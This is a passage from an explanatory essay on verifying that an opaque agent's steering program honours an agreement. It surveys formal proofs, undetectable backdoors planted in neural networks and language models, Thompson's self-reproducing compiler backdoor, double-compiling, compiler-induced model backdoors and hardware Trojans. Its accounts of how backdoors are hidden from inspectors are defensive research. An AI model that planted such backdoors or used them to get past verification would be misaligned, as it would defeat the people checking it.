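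The second step also sets a stricter requirement than B needs. Alfonseca and colleagues require a procedure that allows every harmless program to run, but B can refuse any agent that comes without a proof that it is harmless. B will sometimes refuse a harmless agent and lose a good bargain, but no theorem rules out avoiding every harmful one. A also wants B's trust, so unlike an arbitrary program, it has a reason to choose a design that B can verify.

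Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because it needs powerful sensors and a general-purpose language to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. This objection is serious if "harm" means anything that could go wrong for humanity, but it has less force against an agreement about one region of space, where the restriction applies only to steering. They also say that a judge of whether machines are harmful will, at best, have some positive error rate. This is true only if the judge must rule on every machine and cannot decline.

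Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very small abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. A six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, so watching it for the age of the universe would not have shown that it ever stops. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state machines would stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Even tiny programs can therefore take decades to understand, although these were not written to be understood.

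### What the proof is a proof of

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* states that "a proof is only as good as the theorem that it proves." A badly chosen theorem can leave the recipient worse off by creating false confidence. The example of the drifting stars showed how S could obey a boundary that no longer matched the region. If the theorem covers probes, A may send in a cloud of dust or pay someone else to go. If it covers courses, A may approve a harmless course but let a probe run out of fuel where gravity will carry it across the boundary. B should therefore write the theorem and leave only the proof to A. Even then, the theorem relates the signals entering S to the signals leaving it. Proofs can also cover the hardware, but they still don't establish that a signal corresponds to a particular place in space.

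Programs of this kind still take people a lot of work to write, but AI is reducing that work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) tested how often language models could produce a program together with a machine-checked proof that it met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. These rates don't cleanly rank the languages, but part of the difference is probably that Dafny has an automatic solver that fills in many proof steps, while Lean leaves more of them to the author. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rates are probably out of date. Even a 73% failure rate wouldn't endanger B, because the checker rejects failed proofs. It would affect how long A has to keep trying, but an agent that can send probes between stars can presumably produce a few hundred lines of verified code.

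### Backdoors that nobody can find in the weights

All of this assumes that S is ordinary code. If S is a neural network, its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and A may have no proof to offer even if it is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases B can't detect tampering by studying the weights either.

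Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a trigger its author chose. With a secret key, the company can change the network's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. In A's case, the network would approve or reject courses, and A would use the key to change a few low-order digits of a forbidden course.

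One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature but anyone can check one. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the network. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the network's answer. An inspector who can only submit inputs cannot find one on which the altered model differs from the original without forging a signature. The proof assumes, as nearly all of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the construction does not try to hide the signature check, so an inspector who reads the model's code may well notice it.

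Their other construction is more troubling for B, because it survives a complete reading of the weights. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces networks of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers in each gᵢ are supposed to be random draws from a normal distribution, and training then sets the weights wᵢ. The attacker trains the weights as usual but picks each gᵢ so that adding the secret key to x shifts the input to every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the sum changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer.

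The altered gᵢ look random. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell this network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. Its proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy variables.

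These theorems don't cover a modern language model. When the inspector can read the weights, they apply only to networks with a single hidden layer, and the tampering affects numbers that training leaves fixed, whereas training adjusts all the weights in most networks. "Undetectable" also means only that no algorithm can detect the tampering if its running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. Still, greater intelligence would not let B detect the tampering unless B had found a fast way to solve lattice problems.

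Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the user could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together, while the trainer proves that it did the rest of the training correctly. B could ask A to train a new S this way, but this would not cover A's own mind if A had finished training it before they met.

### Living with a backdoor that may be there

Later work has made the prospects for detection worse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to networks with many layers, under three restrictions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink differences between their inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer hides a secret vector z in the first layer so that, for any input x,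 the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. If A could arrange for z to be the difference between a harmless course and a forbidden one, S would barely distinguish them.

No test can reliably tell such a network from an honestly trained one, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the advantage of the best possible test is roughly √(m/n), and the trainer's advantage over anyone else in finding such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). With a hundredfold compression, these come to 0.1 and about 10^30, although the exact bounds contain further factors. Unlimited computing power doesn't help because honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs. B could find one by exhaustive search but still would not know whether A had planted it.

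Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems. Someone without the key can efficiently find triggers at least as good as the ones the key provides, so the backdoor remains undetectable but gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work from 2026 that plants computationally undetectable backdoors in image classifiers that someone else has already trained, which brings the problem closer to practical systems.

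B could instead try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game in which the defender sees the full program and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can learn from random samples what the program normally does, predict its output on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual output. This works if the backdoor changes a small enough share of the outputs, relative to how varied the possible programs are. With limited computing power, detection still works for any class of programs that an efficient algorithm can learn and, if inputs are uniformly random, for decision trees of moderate size. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, it fails for general circuits of moderate size. The game also assumes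 the trigger is chosen at random, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. But A can choose its own trigger, and B would have to be watching S's inputs on A's machine when the trigger came.

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program P that adds numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two answers. The chance that at least one of these three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. A backdoor aimed at one particular x and y no longer works, because the user rarely asks P to add that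 pair directly.

The method depends on the correct answers having a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their 2024 results for correct answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions they call Fourier-heavy, which include shallow decision trees. If the rule for steering probes were that simple, B could reasonably ask A for a few lines of ordinary code instead. A would also have to wrap its network in this procedure and keep the procedure in place.

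The most encouraging recent result concerns poisoning, where the attacker influences a network only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a training procedure installs a trigger this way, it has learned the rule for recognising that trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko tried to install two rules, each depending on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When learning the rule required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, neither did better than chance.

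A can go beyond poisoning because it trains its own network and can set the weights and random numbers directly. Kaneko's result doesn't cover either of these. B would also need labelled examples of the trigger, which A has good reason to withhold. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, leaves B in roughly the same position. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a trigger by searching for inputs that set it off or by analysing the network's internal activity, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there is none.

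### A simple representative for an opaque agent

If agents can't read each other's minds, one proposal is for each to write a small negotiator program that the other can read and that acts on its behalf. The two negotiators run in a shared computing environment, analyse each other as the programs in the game theory do, and reach a verdict. Both agents have an incentive to make their negotiators easy to understand, but the agents themselves can remain inscrutable, so even humans could take part.

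This answers the objection that superintelligences will be too complicated to prove anything about. But B still needs a reason to think that A will respect the verdict. A could build a negotiator that knows nothing of its real plans, let it make an agreement in good faith, and then break the agreement. Defenders of the proposal point out that both sides gain from cooperation and so have an incentive to make their reliability known, but a dishonest A gains even more from appearing reliable than an honest one.

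So it matters whether the representative only speaks for A or also controls A's engines. Suppose A's mind is a vast neural network and S is a few hundred lines of verified code. If S only announces what A has agreed to, B learns nothing about the probes from a proof about S. If S is the network's only channel to the engines, like the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, and the network can't replace S, the proof does cover the probes, and B doesn't need to read the network, even if it contains backdoors. But B must then check how A has connected its machines, which B can't learn by reading S.

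Even then, S needs its own position sensors, because the network could send it false locations. A is also unlikely to agree to stay out regardless of what B does, so S needs an exception that lets the probes in if B moves in first. A's network would gain by faking evidence of a breach to trigger that exception, so B would have to be sure that S couldn't be fooled.

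## Thompson's compiler and the difference between source and binary

B's second claim is that the binary on A's machines matches S. To check this, B could compile S and compare the result with A's binary. Different compilers translate the same source into different instructions, so B would have to use the compiler that A used, which is itself a binary produced by an earlier compiler.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler could put a backdoor into another program even though neither program's source contained any trace of it. He built up to this in three stages.

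### A program that prints itself

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. It uses quining, the technique that lets CliqueBot contain a description of itself, which works by storing a piece of text once and using it twice. The same trick works in English:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Thompson's C program prints its own source code. It stores most of that code as a list of characters, which it prints once as data and once as code. Thompson points out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it will reproduce along with everything else.

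### A compiler whose source leaves something out

The second stage is possible because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to compile the next. In C, \n stands for the newline character, and the compiler has to replace it with that character's number, 10. The compiler's source defines \n as \n without giving the number, which works because the binary that compiles the source already contains it.

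Thompson shows how a compiler's binary can contain a number that is missing from its source. His example adds a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab, which is character 11. The old compiler rejects source that uses \v, so the programmer first writes 11 in the new compiler's source, compiles it and installs the resulting binary. That binary accepts \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 with \v. From then on, each compiler gets the number from the one that compiled it, and the number no longer appears in the source.

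### A backdoor that puts itself back

The third stage passes on a backdoor in the same way. Its target is login, the Unix program that checks passwords.

1. Thompson adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One recognises the source of login and makes the compiled program accept a password that Thompson knows, as well as the correct one. The other recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces, which it can do because it is a self-reproducing program.
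2. He compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. He deletes both pieces from the source.
4. Whenever anyone compiles the clean source, the installed binary recognises it and puts both pieces back.

The source of login was always clean, and the compiler's source is clean from the third step onwards. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because the corrupted compiler binary does the recompiling. So A could give B the real source of S and of its compiler, and B could read every line of both without finding the exception that lets A's probes through.

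Thompson said he had first read of this possibility in an Air Force report whose title he could no longer find. The report was *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell's study of the security of an early operating system called Multics. Karger and Schell pointed out that the compiler for PL/I, the language of most of Multics's core, was itself written in PL/I, so a "trap door" in the compiler could survive recompilation. They thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, which came to less than $4,000, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times that cost nominal.

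Thompson's actual code became widely available only in 2023, after the programmer Russ Cox asked him for it. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, Cox (2023) reports that it consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, dated June 1975, eight years before the lecture. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler took up 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918, and the corrupted one kept producing corrupted copies from clean source. The code only looks for a few distinctive lines of text and adds something after them, though Cox had expected it to analyse the structure of the programs it attacked. A programmer who rewrote one of those lines, even by chance, would disable the attack. This would hardly be a problem for A, since A wrote S and knows which lines to look for.

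### How the altered compiler came to light

Thompson tried the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, and for years people said that the group never noticed. David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, repeated this claim in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first published in 2005 (Wheeler, 2010). Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* added that the group missed it even when they disassembled the binaries (turned them back into readable instructions), because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too.

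That account is wrong in one respect, and Wheeler has since corrected it on his website, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Thompson explained in 2021 that his code had a bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group, known as PWB, noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the code's self-reproducing part. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, they did this by accident when they rebuilt the compiler from assembly language. Thompson wasn't sure that they ever understood what they had found. They detected a fault in the compiler, but there is no good evidence that they recognised an attack. Cox also rejects a rumour that the backdoor spread from Bell Labs to another company, because Thompson denies it and the technical details don't fit.

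The discovery gives B little reassurance, because an attacker could have found the bug by checking that the compiler reproduced itself exactly, and the version Cox ran doesn't have the bug.

Criminals have mostly used simpler methods. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which put malicious code into the apps built with it. Wheeler cites an estimate by the security company FireEye that it affected more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat. He also repeats a programmer's story about a former graduate student who had poisoned a university compiler so that it reinfected itself and added a backdoor to the login program. The story is only an anecdote, but if it is true, someone has carried out Thompson's full attack in earnest.

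### Compiling the compiler twice

Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, can't make untrusted code safe to use. This is true if the person checking has only one compiler. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to check the first, and Wheeler developed the idea into a test called diverse double-compiling. The test rebuilds a suspect compiler using an independent second compiler and compares the result with the original bit by bit.

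The obvious way to use a second compiler is to compile the suspect compiler's source with it and compare the output with the suspect binary. This fails because the two would differ even if both compilers were honest. Wheeler's procedure gets round this by compiling the source twice:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and check that the output is identical to the suspect binary. This only confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself, which a corrupted one can do as well.
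2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. Call the result the intermediate compiler.
3. Compile the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
4. Compare the result with the suspect binary.

The intermediate compiler contains different instructions from the suspect binary and might run on a different kind of processor. But if the source accurately describes the suspect binary, the two must behave identically, so when each compiles the source, the results should match to the last bit. The suspect binary isn't used in steps 2 and 3, so it can't influence them. If someone had applied the test to Thompson's compiler, step 3 would have produced the clean binary of 10,724 bytes, which doesn't match the suspect binary of 12,918 bytes.

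Wheeler first tried diverse double-compiling on a small C compiler called tcc, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), adds a formal proof that the method works if its assumptions hold. It also reports tests on GCC and on a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

If a compiler passes the test, it does what its source specifies. It could still be harmful, but B can look for backdoors by reading the source. Once B is satisfied with A's compiler, B can use it to compile S and compare the output with the binary that A handed over.

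### If A has reached both compilers

Wheeler's proof depends on assumptions, and an attacker will try to make one of them false. The most important are that compilation is deterministic, that the person checking the binary has the source that matches it, and that the second compiler doesn't contain the same corruption.

A compiler is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same source and settings. A could design a nondeterministic one, perhaps by making its output depend on the time of day, and then blame every mismatch on the clock. This would stop B from completing the test, but it wouldn't produce a false pass. B should treat an unexplained mismatch as a failure and tell A to fix the compiler. B would be unwise to accept A's claim that the remaining differences are harmless, because Wheeler considers this extremely difficult to show when an adversary may have caused them.

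If A gives B the wrong source, the binaries won't match, so again there is no false pass. The greater danger is that A could put the backdoor openly into the source of version 2, use version 2 to build version 3, and delete the backdoor from the source of version 3. If B tested version 1 and has only read the source of version 3 since then, it will miss the backdoor. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack. B can prevent it by repeating the test on each new version or by reading every change between versions.

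The third assumption matters most, because if it fails, a backdoored compiler can pass the test. Cox notes that matching results mean either that both compilers are clean or that both have the same backdoor. If A has corrupted both, the second compiler must insert code into the intermediate compiler that makes it reproduce the suspect binary exactly, including the backdoor, since even one wrong bit would expose A. A must also do this for every compiler that B might use, and Wheeler points out that B can choose one after the attack. B should therefore pick the second compiler only after A has handed over its binary.

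B has several ways of making A's task harder:

- It can use a compiler from before A's compiler existed, which is unlikely to contain a trigger for it, as long as B is sure that nobody has altered the old copy since.
- It can run the test on a different kind of processor and operating system.
- It can rename variables and reorder independent statements in the source before the first compilation, so that a trigger looking for particular text won't find it.
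- It can write the second compiler itself. This is less work than it sounds, because the compiler only has to compile one program and can be very slow.

The second compiler can itself be corrupted, as long as the corruption doesn't affect this test. Using several compilers also helps. If A had an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three compilers, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting all three. But an adversary that can reach one of B's compilers can probably reach the others, so the actual benefit is likely smaller.

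The test is therefore strongest when A and B have had little contact. If they developed on different stars, A could not have tampered with B's compilers, which come from a separate history of computing. B would have to write a new compiler for A's language, but a mistake in it would probably cause a mismatch and so wouldn't help A. The test is weakest if A is much more capable than B and has had access to B's computers for years, because A could then have altered both B's compilers and the program that compares the files.

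### Making builds repeatable

Comparing binaries is useful only if two untampered builds of the same source give the same result. In practice they often don't, because compilers may record the time, the user's name or the folder they ran in. In his small experiment, Cox found that two corrupted compilers differed because each contained the name of its source file. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets an identical binary.

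Reproducible builds have gone from a hobby of a few volunteers to a requirement for some widely used software. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, rated 96.3% of 37,679 source packages as reproducible in its test statistics for the coming version of Debian, a large free operating system. Another 2.0% were not reproducible, and most of the rest failed to build. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering the branch that will become its next release, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. The check matters more if it covers the files people install, and Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a server that tries to rebuild the packages Debian distributes. Another Linux system, openSUSE, has added support for checking reproducibility to its build service, Reproducible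 Builds (2026) reported in the spring.

Progress elsewhere has been less consistent. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Cox thinks almost nobody checks whether the binaries they run match the source, even when it is available. B has far more reason to check than an ordinary user.

Reproducible builds would catch A if it compiled different source code from what it showed B. They wouldn't catch Thompson's compiler, because everyone who rebuilt login with it would get the same backdoored binary and see no mismatch. Reproducible builds therefore help only if B has a compiler it can trust.

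### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another way to get such a compiler is to build it from almost nothing, which programmers call bootstrapping. They start with a seed, a program of a few hundred bytes that turns typed digits into machine instructions and is short enough for a person to check every byte by hand. They use the seed to build a slightly more convenient tool, use that tool to build a simple assembler (a program that translates short names for instructions into the instructions themselves), and then build a basic C compiler. That compiler builds better ones, up to GCC, which can compile a whole operating system. Everything after the seed exists as readable source. The source could still contain a backdoor, but a backdoor couldn't survive only in a binary, because no step uses a binary from outside the chain.

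GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is one of the links in this chain. Wheeler says developers tested it by double-compiling with three versions of GCC on three Linux systems, and got identical binaries each time. He calls this "an awesome application" of his method but notes that the systems share many components, including GCC itself, so they aren't very independent. The developers later used tcc as well.

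Work on bootstrapping continued in 2025 and 2026. Reproducible Builds (2025) covered a presentation that August on live-bootstrap, a project that builds a working system in roughly this way. Wheeler mentions a January 2026 paper by Laurent Huberdeau on building C tools from the shell, the program that reads typed commands on Unix systems. Because many shells were written independently, B could in principle repeat the process with several and compare the results.

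A compiler can avoid Thompson's attack without such a small seed if it never has to compile itself. Cox gives the Go language as an example. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler is a C program, use it to compile Go 1.5, use that to compile Go 1.6, and so on. No compiler built this way can contain a backdoor that exists only in a binary, as long as the C compiler used to build Go 1.4 is trustworthy.

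### Compilers for neural networks

If S is a neural network, it also goes through a compiler, which rearranges the calculations to run faster on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered one of these compilers to add a backdoor to the networks it compiled. The backdoor worked on every input that contained the trigger and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The image trigger contained 300 bits of randomness, so nobody would find it by guessing. The text trigger contained only about 22 bits, but it still did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

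Unlike the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, ImpNet doesn't change the weights. Inspecting the weights, the training data or the network's design can't reveal the backdoor, which doesn't exist until compilation. When Clifford and colleagues converted one compiled network back into readable code, the backdoor accounted for about 600 extra lines in a function of about 12,000. They think that someone who knew about the attack might find these lines, but that detection is intractable in general. They discuss several defences and conclude that the only reliable one is provenance, meaning evidence of where each component came from and how it was made.

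ImpNet is Thompson's attack in a new setting, except that it doesn't reproduce itself. Double-compiling would expose corruption that was only in the compiler's binary, but B would have to find corruption in the compiler's source by reading it.

Later work is more awkward for B, because the compiler can be completely honest. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect the result, and (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example in which a compiler simplifies

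((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0

to 0.1x + 0.2. These are equal in algebra, but the computer may round them differently. When they compared three networks before and after compilation, the outputs always differed, though by less than one part in a million on the scale of the outputs. None of these differences changed the network's decision on any of the 100 inputs they tried.

Chen and colleagues then built networks that amplified these tiny differences. The trigger had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation by official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time, while decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same. This held for six networks, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar attacks on four small language models that succeeded about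 90% of the time on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found inputs that made 31 of them change their answer after compilation. Probably nobody planted these changes. The researchers searched for inputs where a model's top two answers were nearly tied, so that a very small difference could reverse their order.

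None of the checks described so far would stop this attack. The compiler's source is clean, its binary matches its source, and anyone who compiles the network the same way could get the same result. The binary on A's machine would be exactly what an honest compiler produces from S, but it would still behave differently from the network B examined. B would have to examine the compiled version, or require S to specify the exact order and rounding of every calculation and the compiler to preserve them. The second option would probably make the network slower, but A could accept that if the network only had to approve courses.

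### How much further down the problem goes

Thompson said that he could have put the bug in any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader (which places a program in memory before it runs) or microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. He thought the bug would be harder to find at lower levels. Karger and Schell had already described a trap door in a computer's start-up code that could insert other trap doors each time the machine was switched on. They considered it relatively safe from detection because start-up code was usually complex and poorly understood.

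When Wheeler announced his dissertation, the security researcher Evron (2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*) objected in a mailing-list exchange that the problem could go on forever, and that at some point people always have to take something "on blind faith". Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can cover other components too. A tester could treat all the software on a machine, including the operating system and start-up code, as one large compiler and rebuild it on a separate system. If the result matched, the tested files would contain no unexplained software.

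This greatly reduces the trusted base, the components that a check assumes work correctly and doesn't test. In 1984 it included every compiler binary in the chain, back to the first. B can now reduce the software part to a seed short enough to read in an afternoon, or replace that part with several independent compilers that A would have had to corrupt in exactly matching ways. But B still has to run the seed on a processor, and usually on an operating system that B hasn't yet rebuilt.

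B can run its checks on several processors of its choice, but it can't choose the processor that steers A's probes. Wheeler thinks double-compiling could in principle apply to hardware, but B would need a way to tell whether two chips are the same. That is much harder than comparing two files and may require finding a single malicious component. B has also compared only the file that A handed over, and A's processor may be running something else.

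## Whether the hardware does what its design says

Suppose B has proved that S keeps the probes out, and has rebuilt S with a compiler it trusts and got exactly A's binary. So far B has only compared texts with other texts. The third claim, that A's hardware executes the binary, is about a physical object. In the late 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued over whether a proof can establish anything about such an object.

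### Whether a proof can be about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) that proof as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He held that deductive proof applies to an algorithm, the abstract procedure a program carries out, because an algorithm is a logical structure. A program, in his sense, sits in the memory of a real computer and causes things to happen there. He thought people can learn what a physical object will do only through experience, which never gives certainty.

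Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that deductive reasoning can in principle find all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The logician Barwise quoted this claim in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader pointed out that he had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment" after the mention of executing a program. Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. The game theorists' symbol for a program has the same kind of double meaning.

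In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers in the field called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They denied that anyone promised an absolute guarantee, and they pointed to existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied in print that these are physical things too, and that only inconclusive methods apply to them.

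Other critics granted much of this but thought it mattered little. Bevier and two colleagues, whose letter Barwise quotes, accepted that a physical AND gate (a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are) doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart. But they said that denying any relation between the two means denying that physical science is possible. Paulson (2025) makes a similar reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, pointing out that E = mc² is also a theorem and has had dramatic physical effects. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary.

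Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of Fetzer's claim. If a specification is so weak that anything satisfies it, one step of logic proves that a real program running on a real machine satisfies it. This shows that Fetzer's claim was too broad, but it doesn't help B, because many machines would enter the region.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the letters suggests. In a newsgroup exchange between Fetzer and Martin (1990), Fetzer described the issue as how confident people need to be that a system will perform as intended, and Martin found almost nothing in his summary to dispute. B faces the same question, because B has a proof about S but only evidence about the machine.

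The debate mostly left out adversaries. Engineers trust their model of a chip because its predictions keep coming true. Natural exceptions to the model aren't timed to do the most harm, but A might time them that way. Paulson remarks that testing a computer is unlike test-driving a car, unless the car drove beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. He was describing ordinary bugs, but A could choose the condition that triggers the failure.

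### What the model leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of the software's correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model, which keeps some details of the world and drops the rest. The proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but it doesn't show that the model fits the world.

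Smith makes the same point about simulation, which tests a program against the model but can't test the model itself. If B simulates A's chip from the design files, it won't learn whether the physical chip matches them.

Smith considered hardware "by far the easiest" level of a system to get right, though he mentions a faulty chip that once put random digits into a count of Soviet missiles. Barwise warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", or confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. But he thought the models of computers were better than most, because people know quite well how computers work, and that users and surroundings were much harder to model. Both men were mainly concerned with machines whose builders wanted them to work.

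### How far proof now reaches

Proofs have since extended closer to the hardware. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues verified a controller that switches a light on or off in response to network commands. They described the application, the drivers (programs that operate attached devices), the compiler and the processor in Coq, a proof-checking program like Lean, and proved one theorem about the whole system. Bugs often arise where two layers meet, because the developers of each layer made slightly different assumptions. Proving both layers against the same description of the boundary exposes these mismatches.

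The theorem is about the signals that the processor exchanges with other devices through its pins. In outline, it permits a start-up sequence and then any number of rounds, each of which takes one of three forms:

- The processor reads a valid command from the network chip and sets the light's pin to match.
- It reads an invalid message and leaves the pin alone.
- It finds no message waiting.

If the memory starts out holding the compiled program, the signals exchanged so far always form the beginning of a permitted sequence. A theorem like this also makes Thompson's attack much less worrying, because it covers the binary itself and B would only have to trust the proof checker.

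The theorem doesn't guarantee that the light will ever change, since a processor that stopped for good would still have produced the beginning of a permitted sequence. It also covers the system only as far as the pins. A "command" is whatever the network chip reports, and "the light is on" means that one pin carries a certain voltage. The theorem would still be true if someone connected that pin to a different lamp. Likewise, B couldn't learn where the probe is from a similar theorem about A's processor.

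The theorem is also about a written description of the processor. Ordinary, unverified tools turned that description into settings for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture, and the theorem doesn't cover the FPGA's silicon.

Later work covers more complicated software. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a small server that runs without an operating system. Their specification connects the server's machine code to network packets and to the mathematics of its cryptography. They compare such projects by how many layers one proof covers, how varied the tools are, and how little of the tools' own code people must trust.

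The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have proved that on RISC-V processors its C code does what the specification says, its machine code does what the C code does, and the specification prevents an application from changing data without permission. A could use something like seL4 to stop its neural network from overwriting S on the same machine.

People still test seL4. Gerwin Klein, one of its verification experts, told Paulson that the tests cover code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the interface is what people intended. Paulson also mentions that researchers found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, but only in its unverified parts. This is a good record for the proofs, but an attacker could also use it to decide where to look.

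### Chips that depart from their designs

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate change that makes a chip misbehave, usually only in rare circumstances. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described one that adds no components. Manufacturers put small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Becker and colleagues changed only the dopants in some transistors and left the wiring the same. They applied the method to the design of a random number generator used in Intel processors. The change cut the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to a number the attacker could choose, such as 32. 32 bits allow about four billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and standard statistical tests of randomness.

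In 2016, a University of Michigan team presented A2, an analogue Trojan about the size of a single logic gate. It stores electric charge when the processor repeats a rare operation, and eventually gives the attacker control. The team had a processor manufactured with A2 inside. The attack worked, and none of the ordinary programs they ran triggered it.

Engineers usually verify a design that treats every wire as carrying 0 or 1. That description leaves out the gradual buildup of charge, so no proof or simulation at that level could reveal A2, however careful B was. The problem is the same as with the moon at Thule, except that somebody adds A2 to the hardware deliberately.

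Both Trojans were academic demonstrations, and nobody seems to have publicly confirmed either kind in a commercial chip. Such Trojans may be rare, or very few people may be able to look for them.

### Faults that nobody planted

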